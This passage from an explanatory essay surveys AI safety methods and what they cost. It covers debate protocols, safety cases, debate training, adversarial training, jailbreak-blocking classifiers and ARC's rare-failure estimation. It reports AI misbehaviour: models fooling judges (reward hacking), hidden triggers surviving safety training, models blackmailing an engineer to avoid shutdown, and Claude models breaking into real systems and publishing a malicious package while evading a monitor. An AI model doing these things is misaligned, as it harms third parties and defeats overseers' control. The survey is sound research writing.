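In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept that limitation and try to save human effort. Alice writes out every step of a procedure, including the questions it would put to a person. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

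Suppose the procedure takes $T$ steps and each question for a person is $l$ bits long. If human judgements are consistent and the debaters can cross-examine copies of each other, the honest debater always wins with

$$O(T\log T)\ \text{computation},\qquad O(l\log T)\ \text{judging time},\qquad O(1)\ \text{human judgements}.$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors, so $O(1)$ means a number that doesn't grow with $T$. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

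People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have another theorem for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and says that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem requires that changing the probability of every judgement by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K\delta$. The honest debater then needs $O(K^2T\log T)$ computation and the judge needs $O(K^2)$ human judgements. The honest side wins at least three times in five, and developers can repeat the debate to make this more reliable.

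Measured against the written procedure, the honest debater's overhead is a factor of $\log T$, or about 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. This grows slowly, but it doesn't fall towards zero, so the bound is too weak to meet Christiano's sublinear condition. The constants matter too. With $K=1$, the published protocol settles one objection by collecting

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20\ \text{million}$$

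human judgements. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and in practice a model could predict most of the answers. Still, a number can be constant and much too large.

A more basic problem is that $T$ counts the steps of an argument people could check, while a trained AI may reach its answer in far fewer steps. Suppose an AI can diagnose a faulty engine in a billion operations, but an argument a person could follow takes a trillion steps. With the factor of 40, the honest debater needs about 40,000 times as much computation as the unaligned system. If the AI's knowledge comes from patterns that nobody can turn into such an argument, the theorem doesn't apply.

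### Requiring arguments that survive small errors

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After $d$ levels, a human judgement settles the last point.

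Alice earns points by correctly predicting Bob's errors. If one of her ten subclaims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can reject the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and Alice can't earn points from the flaw.

But Bob could use the same reply against an honest argument that depends on every detail being right. The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers that may contain errors, and $M$ the rule that combines them into a conclusion. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each answer in $z'$ has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

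$$P\big(M(z') \ne M(z)\big) \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

If a conclusion needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true, $\rho$ equals $q$. If it rests on three true pieces of evidence and any two are enough, $\rho$ is only 1.5, because the conclusion fails only if two of them fail together. Mathematical proofs are usually like the first case, while conclusions drawn from many scientific studies can be closer to the second.

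The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, she can expect a score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, on all but a small fraction of questions. And for every Alice, honest or not, some Bob can hold her average score over all questions to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

Bob needs at most $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ calls to Alice's model, where $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is a margin of error that developers choose. This bound doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice can't gain by making her argument fragile. But an honest Alice who has only a fragile argument also loses, so developers lose some capability.

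Suppose an argument has ten levels, and each point rests on three pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough. The argument has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ end points, but $\rho^d = 1.5^{10}$ is only about 58. Developers would need dozens of debates to get a useful training signal, whereas randomly checking a fragile argument could take tens of thousands.

The limit on Bob's computation is much less encouraging. If $\eta$ is a tenth of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, the formula allows him about $10^{11}$ calls to Alice's model for each unit of $n$, before counting the unstated constants. This is far more computation than working through all 59,049 end points would take. The protocol takes less computation than the full argument only when the argument is much deeper, because the protocol's computation grows by a factor of about $\rho^2 = 2.25$ per level and the full argument grows by a factor of 3. A trained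 estimator might need far less computation than the proof allows, but the proof doesn't establish an acceptable tax at this size.

According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three new co-authors found and fixed the error. This is a milder case of a problem Wei Dai had warned Christiano about, in which systems with security proofs turned out to be insecure.

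### A stronger guarantee and a limit

The same three researchers then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

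In the three-evidence example, Alice says all three pieces of evidence are sound. If her conclusion is false, at least two must be unsound, so Bob picks an unsound one at random with probability at least 2/3. Over ten levels, he catches her with probability at least $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1 in 58. About 173 debates give him at least a 95% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking everything would take 59,049 judgements. In general, $O(\rho^d\log n)$ debates are enough to make an undetected lie very unlikely.

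The new guarantee is also closer to Christiano's standard. The prover-estimator theorem limits average error, so a model could be right 99% of the time and wrong on the questions that matter most. Li and colleagues prove their result for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. Their guarantee covers the worst-case question and opponent, but it doesn't cover everything a network might learn from being trained on the game.

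They also prove that the number of queries can't fall much further. Any protocol that relies only on querying human judgements, without assuming anything about how those judgements relate to one another, needs at least on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find a flaw reliably. Cleverer rules therefore won't remove the extra queries that fragile arguments require.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. They show that a single untrusted AI can prove its answer, but the answer must still be one that would stay the same if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements behind it were wrong. One version needs $O(1/\varepsilon)$ judgements, which is on the order of a hundred when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

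### What must hold beyond the theorem

In addition to a theorem, a developer needs evidence that a particular trained model behaves as the theorem predicts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what this would take in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

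In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman AI to do research, and the main danger is that it sabotages the work with false results. One copy of the AI advises staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The case for safety depends on four claims being true.

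| Claim | How it could fail | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found roughly the best way to play | The model avoids trying some winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them | No reliable way to rule this out |
| The best way to play is to give correct answers nearly all the time | Judges share a bias, a debater uses one word in two senses, or sound conclusions have only unstable arguments | A theorem for part of the claim, but little evidence for the rest |
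| The error rate stays low in use | The model behaves differently once training ends | The company keeps debating the model's work and retraining it |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The model coordinates its errors, perhaps across several runs | Isolation, resets and an analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. The precautions also add to the alignment tax, because every answer and action goes through debate, the final paper has to pass several more debates, and the AI can't work on questions that involve value judgements.

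*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers tend to write safety cases to justify a finished system, while engineers in other dangerous industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate proposal partly avoids this criticism because retraining continues during use, but it still relies on the company to identify the hazards beforehand.

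### What happens when developers train with debate?

An August 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind tested the claim that debate rewards correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which solved 66.7% of the test problems itself, acted as judge. The judge saw only the proposed solution in the ordinary setup. In the debate setup, it also saw a critique, and the model being trained learned to write both solutions and critiques.

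Without debate, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching known answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. Training with debate was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train the critic.

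The experiment also ran into a problem that the theorems assume doesn't occur. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also left an honest critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The debates had one critique and sometimes a reply, so they didn't test the recursive protocols either.

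Results with other judges vary. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not by a statistically significant amount. These raw scores don't adjust for what the judges believed before the debate. The paper's result for humans is encouraging for debates that people judge, but developers would want AI to do most of the judging because human time is expensive.

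Christiano also wants methods to keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. In all four games, success became less likely as the AI grew stronger relative to its overseer.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Even if debate training works, it leaves some errors. Whether a developer can accept them depends on whether the stakes are low or high, a distinction Christiano drew in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, so developers have time to notice the problem and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, one bad decision can be catastrophic.

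More precisely, let $D$ be the most harm a single decision can do and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it. The stakes are low if $Dk$ is small compared with everything that could be lost. If debate leaves an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the bound that Buhl and colleagues suggest for the average loss over $T$ decisions is

$$O\!\left(D\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{T}} + \varepsilon\right)\right).$$

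Retraining makes the first term shrink over time, but the second remains. The bound is useful only if $D$ is small.

Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% of them, or ten, are bad. If sabotage would take 50 bad actions, the agent can't succeed, however cleverly it chooses its ten. But the same error rate offers almost no protection if a single action is enough, such as sending out a hidden program that lets the agent escape. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every error is as harmful as the setting allows, so their case depends heavily on the offline data centre and the resets.

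They expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. A model could behave well in training and wait for one good opportunity to cause a catastrophe, when retraining it afterwards would be too late. They suggest debating proposed actions before the AI carries them out, and searching for situations in which the model would behave badly, but they are far from confident that either would be enough. In the nearer term, they hope to use debate on early, tightly confined systems that do alignment research, so that better methods are ready before anyone has to rely on an AI in a high-stakes setting.

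## Can training against discovered failures make a model reliable everywhere?

To prevent rare catastrophes, developers can use adversarial training, in which they search for situations where a model behaves badly, train it to behave well in them, and search again. In February 2018 Christiano listed this as one of three ways to improve a model's worst-case behaviour, along with verification (proving that no input makes the model misbehave) and interpretability (examining the model's internal workings). He thought the difficulty of making models behave well in the worst case was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing techniques might turn out to be impossible.

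Verification needs a precise definition of misbehaviour, which nobody can write for an AI with a general job. Christiano suggested using a trained model of a careful overseer as the definition. This model could be very slow, because developers wouldn't need it once the AI was in use. A commenter expected that a proof covering every input would need far more verdicts from the overseer model than training does, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that verification might add little overhead if the property was easy to satisfy and the task itself took up most of the AI's capacity.

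He had a similar hope for adversarial training. According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, he wanted a definition of acceptable behaviour under which always behaving acceptably wouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing would both be acceptable. If such a definition exists, a model could be worst-case robust without losing much capability, but developers would still have to find its failures.

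### Failures that testers can't trigger

Christiano illustrated the problem by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. Finding the first $N$ then takes

$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^N = 2^{N+1} - 2 \ \text{seconds}.$$

At this rate, developers would find 23 failures in a year of searching and only ten more in a thousand years. A widely used system will encounter far more situations than its developers can search, so some of the failures they missed will probably occur.

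Other failures are too hard for any realistic search to find. In one of Christiano's examples, a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but testers would have to find the factors to trigger the failure, and nobody has published them. If someone eventually does, any copy of the model that reads them could misbehave.

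The same problem arises whenever a trigger is easier to recognize than to produce. For example, a model could wait for a date after its training ends. Testers can fake a date, but a capable model may notice other signs that it is still being tested.

Even a model that can't tell training from use could misbehave at random and hope that it isn't caught. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers developers who start with no idea how reliable a model is and then see it behave acceptably for $n$ training steps. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ steps is

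$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

If a model is in use for as many steps as it completed without failure in training, the chance that it fails at least once in use is about 50%. To reduce that chance to 1%, developers would need about 99 failure-free training steps for every step in use.

### Describing the trigger

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the searcher's job easier. The searcher only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge then estimates how the model would behave in that situation. The judge is a more capable system built from the model, with people involved at least at first.

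In the version that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops, the risk from a described situation $s$ is

$$R(s) = P(s \text{ arises in use}) \times P(\text{model acts unacceptably} \mid s).$$

Training penalizes the model according to the riskiest description the searcher can find. Suppose the judge estimates a 1% chance that the model will encounter the factors and a 50% chance that it would then turn on its users. The estimated risk is 0.5%, and training can start to reduce it before anyone has factored the number.

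Christiano wanted to limit which descriptions the searcher could use, because no model could pass if the searcher could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The later version instead relies on the first probability in the formula, so a description counts for little if inputs that fit it are unlikely to arise.

The judge can't run the model on an input that nobody can write, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from its internal workings. Christiano saw hope for this because gradient descent makes part of a network capable only if that part does something on the training data. He reasoned that deliberately causing harm takes capability, so a harmful plan would have to use parts of the network that developers can already observe working on that data.

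But he warned against repeatedly training a model on whatever its developers find inside it, because this might remove only the failures people can understand. If developers discovered a potential catastrophe by looking inside the model and weren't very confident in their methods, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

The judge might also share the model's faults, since developers build it from the same model. They might avoid this by using an older version they still trust as the judge, and checking the new version often enough that it never becomes able to deceive the old one.

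### Redwood's injury filter

In 2022 Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried ordinary adversarial training on a small problem that Christiano had suggested (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). One language model added a sentence to a short piece of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

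The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary stories and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that contained injuries but that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's rating and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on the new examples after each round.

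| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool the classifier by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless ordinary text blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Raters' preference for filtered over unfiltered text (50% means no loss of quality) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

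Attacks took about twice as long after the training, and ordinary performance didn't suffer. But the classifier didn't get better at catching injuries in ordinary text.

The filter also required the first model to write extra sentences, which the quality ratings don't capture. To be cautious, the researchers set the filter to reject 50–60% of the sentences the model proposed, so the model had to write 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it could use. That is a performance tax of 100–150% by Leike's measure. The tax came from the cautious setting, since every version of the classifier rejected about as much.

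The researchers later wrote that their original announcement had been too positive and that they regretted misleading readers. One of them had used the tool to produce a passage with an egregious injury in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of being injurious. They suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had reused simple tricks, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of attacks.

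The researchers didn't think their experiment ruled out adversarial training, because more frequent retraining or a larger classifier might have done better. They also thought they had chosen the wrong kind of failure. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and that mistake is acceptable even under Christiano's standard. For future work they preferred failures that take skill, such as a model hacking the data centre it runs in, because a model can avoid these by not attempting them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how thoroughly developers have to search for failures than of whether a model can learn never to attempt harm.

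Later research on planted behaviours was closer to the RSA-2048 example. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Hubinger and colleagues found that models trained to misbehave when they saw a secret trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training, and that adversarial training sometimes made them better at hiding the misbehaviour. This is evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but because the researchers planted the behaviour, it is not evidence that ordinary training often creates one.

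### Putting classifiers around a model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and block its harmful answers. Anthropic uses classifiers for this, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field.

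In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models generated training examples of both, along with many attempts to get past the classifiers. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. A later version blocked over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version used 23.7% more computing power to run and raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The human testing was on the prototype,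 which refused many more requests than the later version.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts to get around a classifier system of the earlier design. The researchers replaced it with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, and testers then found two such weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate. This is weak evidence of improvement, because even at the old rate there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

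The researchers then made it much cheaper. In the final system, a simple classifier checks every exchange by reusing calculations the guarded model has already made, and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive check. This costs less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier and flags 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. If the original system still added 23.7%, the final one would add roughly

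$$\frac{23.7\% \times 1.5}{40} \approx 0.9\%.$$

This is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic had also changed the underlying models. Still, the overhead of this defence fell greatly within about a year, which is encouraging for anyone who wants alignment methods to be competitive.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. The strength of this evidence depends on who was searching. Participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme also found no such jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

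The classifiers' task is also easier than a general alignment method's would be. Developers can say in advance which weapons information is forbidden, and a classifier can usually recognize it in the text. Developers would find it much harder to list the ways an AI could sabotage work that its overseers don't fully understand.

### Training that carries over

Blocking harmful answers doesn't change what a model tries to do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied training intended to change that. Earlier Anthropic research had found that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

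To fix these failures, the researchers generated about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI passed up an unethical way of reaching its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model then misbehaved in 15% of tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, down from 22%.

When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, misbehaviour fell further, to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The training had mostly fixed the behaviour the researchers were measuring, so the test became a worse guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

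The researchers got a better result by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In the tests, by contrast, the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on its decision. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice data, the model did as well on the tests as with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Improvements from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

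This is good evidence that inexpensive training can improve a model's behaviour in situations it wasn't trained on. Three million tokens is very little data for a large developer, so the alignment tax is very low. But the benefit depended heavily on details of the training. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to better fit its principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

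Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and they acknowledge that more capable models may need different ones. Their approach therefore relies on facts about how networks generalize, so it doesn't meet Christiano's 2021 standard. The audits also cover a limited set of situations, and the researchers say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

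### The break-ins of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth in September, when it published an assessment of the incidents. In each test, a model had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

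In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

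Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that the company it was attacking was real but assumed it had permission. When researchers replayed its decisions, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when those systems displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the instructions clearly prohibited such actions.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the assigned task. On this account, the incidents fall short of what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, although the models did serious things that nobody wanted. Unauthorized actions can also happen without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security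 Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Nobody had thought of it, though such an exercise isn't hard to build, unlike an input containing the factors of RSA-2048. When Anthropic did build a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

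The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, and in these tests they were right. Researchers can make a test look real, but they can't safely let a model attack real systems to see what it does. They therefore can't learn from simulated runs how often a model would mistake a real target for a simulated one and attack it.

Extra training reduced the biased reasoning. Anthropic altered some training tasks so that the model could finish them only by getting around a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. When researchers continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these tasks, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released model scored about 4.1.

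Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but didn't use them to train the model it released, partly because employees found the model trained without them much more usable. It now considers this a mistake. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of what one company's training left uncorrected than of the best that current methods could do.

Anthropic's classifiers against hacking would have blocked the three incidents that the company studied in depth, but it had switched such safeguards off for the tests, as is usual. A monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was shown the model's reasoning, which included claims that nothing was real, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

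### When testers stop finding failures

A commenter on the 2018 essay about worst-case techniques argued that a searcher with enough help might find every way a model could fail catastrophically, but that it would be very hard to know it had found them all. These results fit that distinction well. Some current model might already be one that would never try to cause a catastrophe, but a model with an undiscovered failure would pass the same tests.

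These results also do not show that worst-case reliability is impossible or necessarily resource-intensive. Redwood's classifier was small and its search limited, and Anthropic could build the missing scenario behind the 2026 incidents once it knew to look for it. Attacks on the classifiers became harder to find even as the defence came to need fewer resources. These are good reasons to keep searching for failures and training against them, especially when the stakes are low.

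For a failure that must never happen even once, developers need evidence about how the model would behave in situations they can't stage. Broad training may help good behaviour carry over to those situations, but it gives no upper limit on how often the model will fail in them. Relaxed adversarial training was meant to provide such a limit, but it needs a judge that can predict what a model would do from its internal workings. ARC is now also trying to make such predictions possible.

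## Can rare failures be predicted from a model's internals at an affordable cost?

ARC hopes to replace the judge in relaxed adversarial training with an algorithm that deduces from a model's weights how often the model will fail. The algorithm would need to use little enough compute to be practical for developers of competitive systems. ARC calls its output a mechanistic estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple scheme that would use such estimates. A catastrophe detector $C$ examines an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers might build the detector from a group of language models that investigate each output at length, which could make it too slow to check everything a deployed model does. The model $M$ turns an input $x$ into an output, and $D$ is a probability distribution over inputs. The chance of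 catastrophe is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big].$$

Developers adjust $D$ to raise this number and train $M$ to lower it. This is a form of adversarial training, but ARC wants $D$ to be flexible enough to cover inputs that nobody can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

One weakness of the scheme is that a model more capable than the detector may fool it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. But an ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

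ARC has concentrated on another weakness, which is that developers have to measure the chance of catastrophe before they can reduce it. If failures are rare enough, random samples will almost never include one, so the measured rate will usually be zero and training will have no failures to learn from.

### Three unlikely conditions

ARC illustrates its alternative with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose the conditions are that the model switches off a monitor, copies its own weights and deletes the logs, and that each happens on one input in a million. If an analysis of $M$, $C$ and $D$ shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

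$$10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}\times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Measuring this directly would take roughly $10^{18}$ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about a million each, or $3\times 10^6$ in total. Those samples would yield about one example of each event. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take a hundred times as many samples with either method, so the ratio between the two totals would stay the same.

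The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If the model does all three things whenever it has a plan to escape, the chance of catastrophe could be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher than estimated. So the analysis has to find anything in the model that links the conditions, as such a plan would.

A small logic circuit shows how an explanation can correct a wrong estimate. The circuit checks whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and whether $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, and it outputs 1 if both checks pass. Each input is independently 1 half the time, so each check passes with probability 1/4. Treating the checks as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the right answer is 1/8 because both checks use $x_2$. An explanation only needs to identify the shared input, and the estimator can then calculate the correct probability.

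ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations for real networks. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because it only has to be useful to the algorithm that makes the estimate. Most interpretability research instead looks for a partial account that a person can understand.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that explanations can always make up for the lack of samples. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$, with the catastrophe detector included as its last stage. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle is that every kind of network has an estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant multiple of $\theta$, such that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$:

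1. $G$ runs in time $O\big(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\big)$.
2. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$.
3. It is mechanistic.

Running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and averaging the results takes as long as the first condition allows, and its average error equals the limit in the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network and must be at least as accurate as the average of their results.

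The third condition rules out ordinary sampling. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, an estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose an estimator tries 100 of a network's $2^n$ possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. If its explanation gives no reason for this and otherwise suggests an average of zero, it may report only an average of $100/2^n$, whereas a sampler would report 1. The restriction matters for alignment because a deceptive model can behave well on every examined input for a reason that doesn't apply to the others.

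ARC uses an example to show why deduction might keep up with sampling. A circuit seems, on a simple analysis, to output 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference comes from shared inputs, as in the small circuit above, the explanation can include that fact and the estimator needs no runs. Alternatively, the circuit might depend on only ten of its input bits and happen to output 1 slightly less often than 0. The explanation then lists the ten bits, and the estimator checks all 1,024 combinations.

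As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring a single explanation to help with many questions. The network gets an extra input $c$ that represents the question, and the estimator's error, averaged over random choices of $c$, must be no worse than a sampler's. ARC can't require accuracy on every $c$, since a question could encode an arbitrary computer program that the explanation doesn't cover.

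This gives the principle an unusual mix of worst-case and average-case demands. It applies to every $\theta$, so it covers anything a network might learn, as Christiano asked in 2021. But it requires accuracy only on typical questions, and a developer worried about catastrophe will want to ask very specific questions that may not be typical.

Matching sampling isn't enough for rare failures either. If a model fails with probability $p$, an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of $p^2$, and it meets the error bound whenever

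$$p^2 \le \varepsilon^2 p(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Given the computing time of 10,000 runs, it meets the principle for any failure rarer than about one in 10,000. ARC is therefore relying on more than the principle implies. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling on any network to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The three-condition example makes this plausible.

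### What an explanation would cost

An explanation is no use if developers can't find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle that it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ (the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data) into parameters $\theta$. An explaining algorithm $E$ follows the same training run and builds up $\pi$ as the network learns. ARC conjectures that for every $T$ there is an $E$ with

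$$\mathrm{Time}(E) \le O\big(\mathrm{Time}(T)\big)$$

whose explanations are good enough for the estimator to match sampling.

If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the alignment tax is 100%, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". In 2022, Christiano forecast that alignment would receive at most half of all investment, which makes 100% about the highest tax society would accept. A tax that stays at 100% at every scale also fails his sublinear condition. Still, developers would incur most of the tax during training, because ARC expects them to use the estimates to align an ordinary network and then deploy it.

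The actual tax could be higher. The notation $O(\cdot)$ ignores constant factors, so an explaining algorithm that takes ten times as long as training would also satisfy the conjecture, with a tax of 1,000%. Developers also have to compute the estimates. Each one can take as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the model and the detector together, and developers would need many estimates to train against the result.

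This version also gives up some worst-case reliability, because it averages the error over training runs. An estimator could do well on average but badly underestimate the danger of the model produced by one run in a thousand.

### Rare outputs in small transformers

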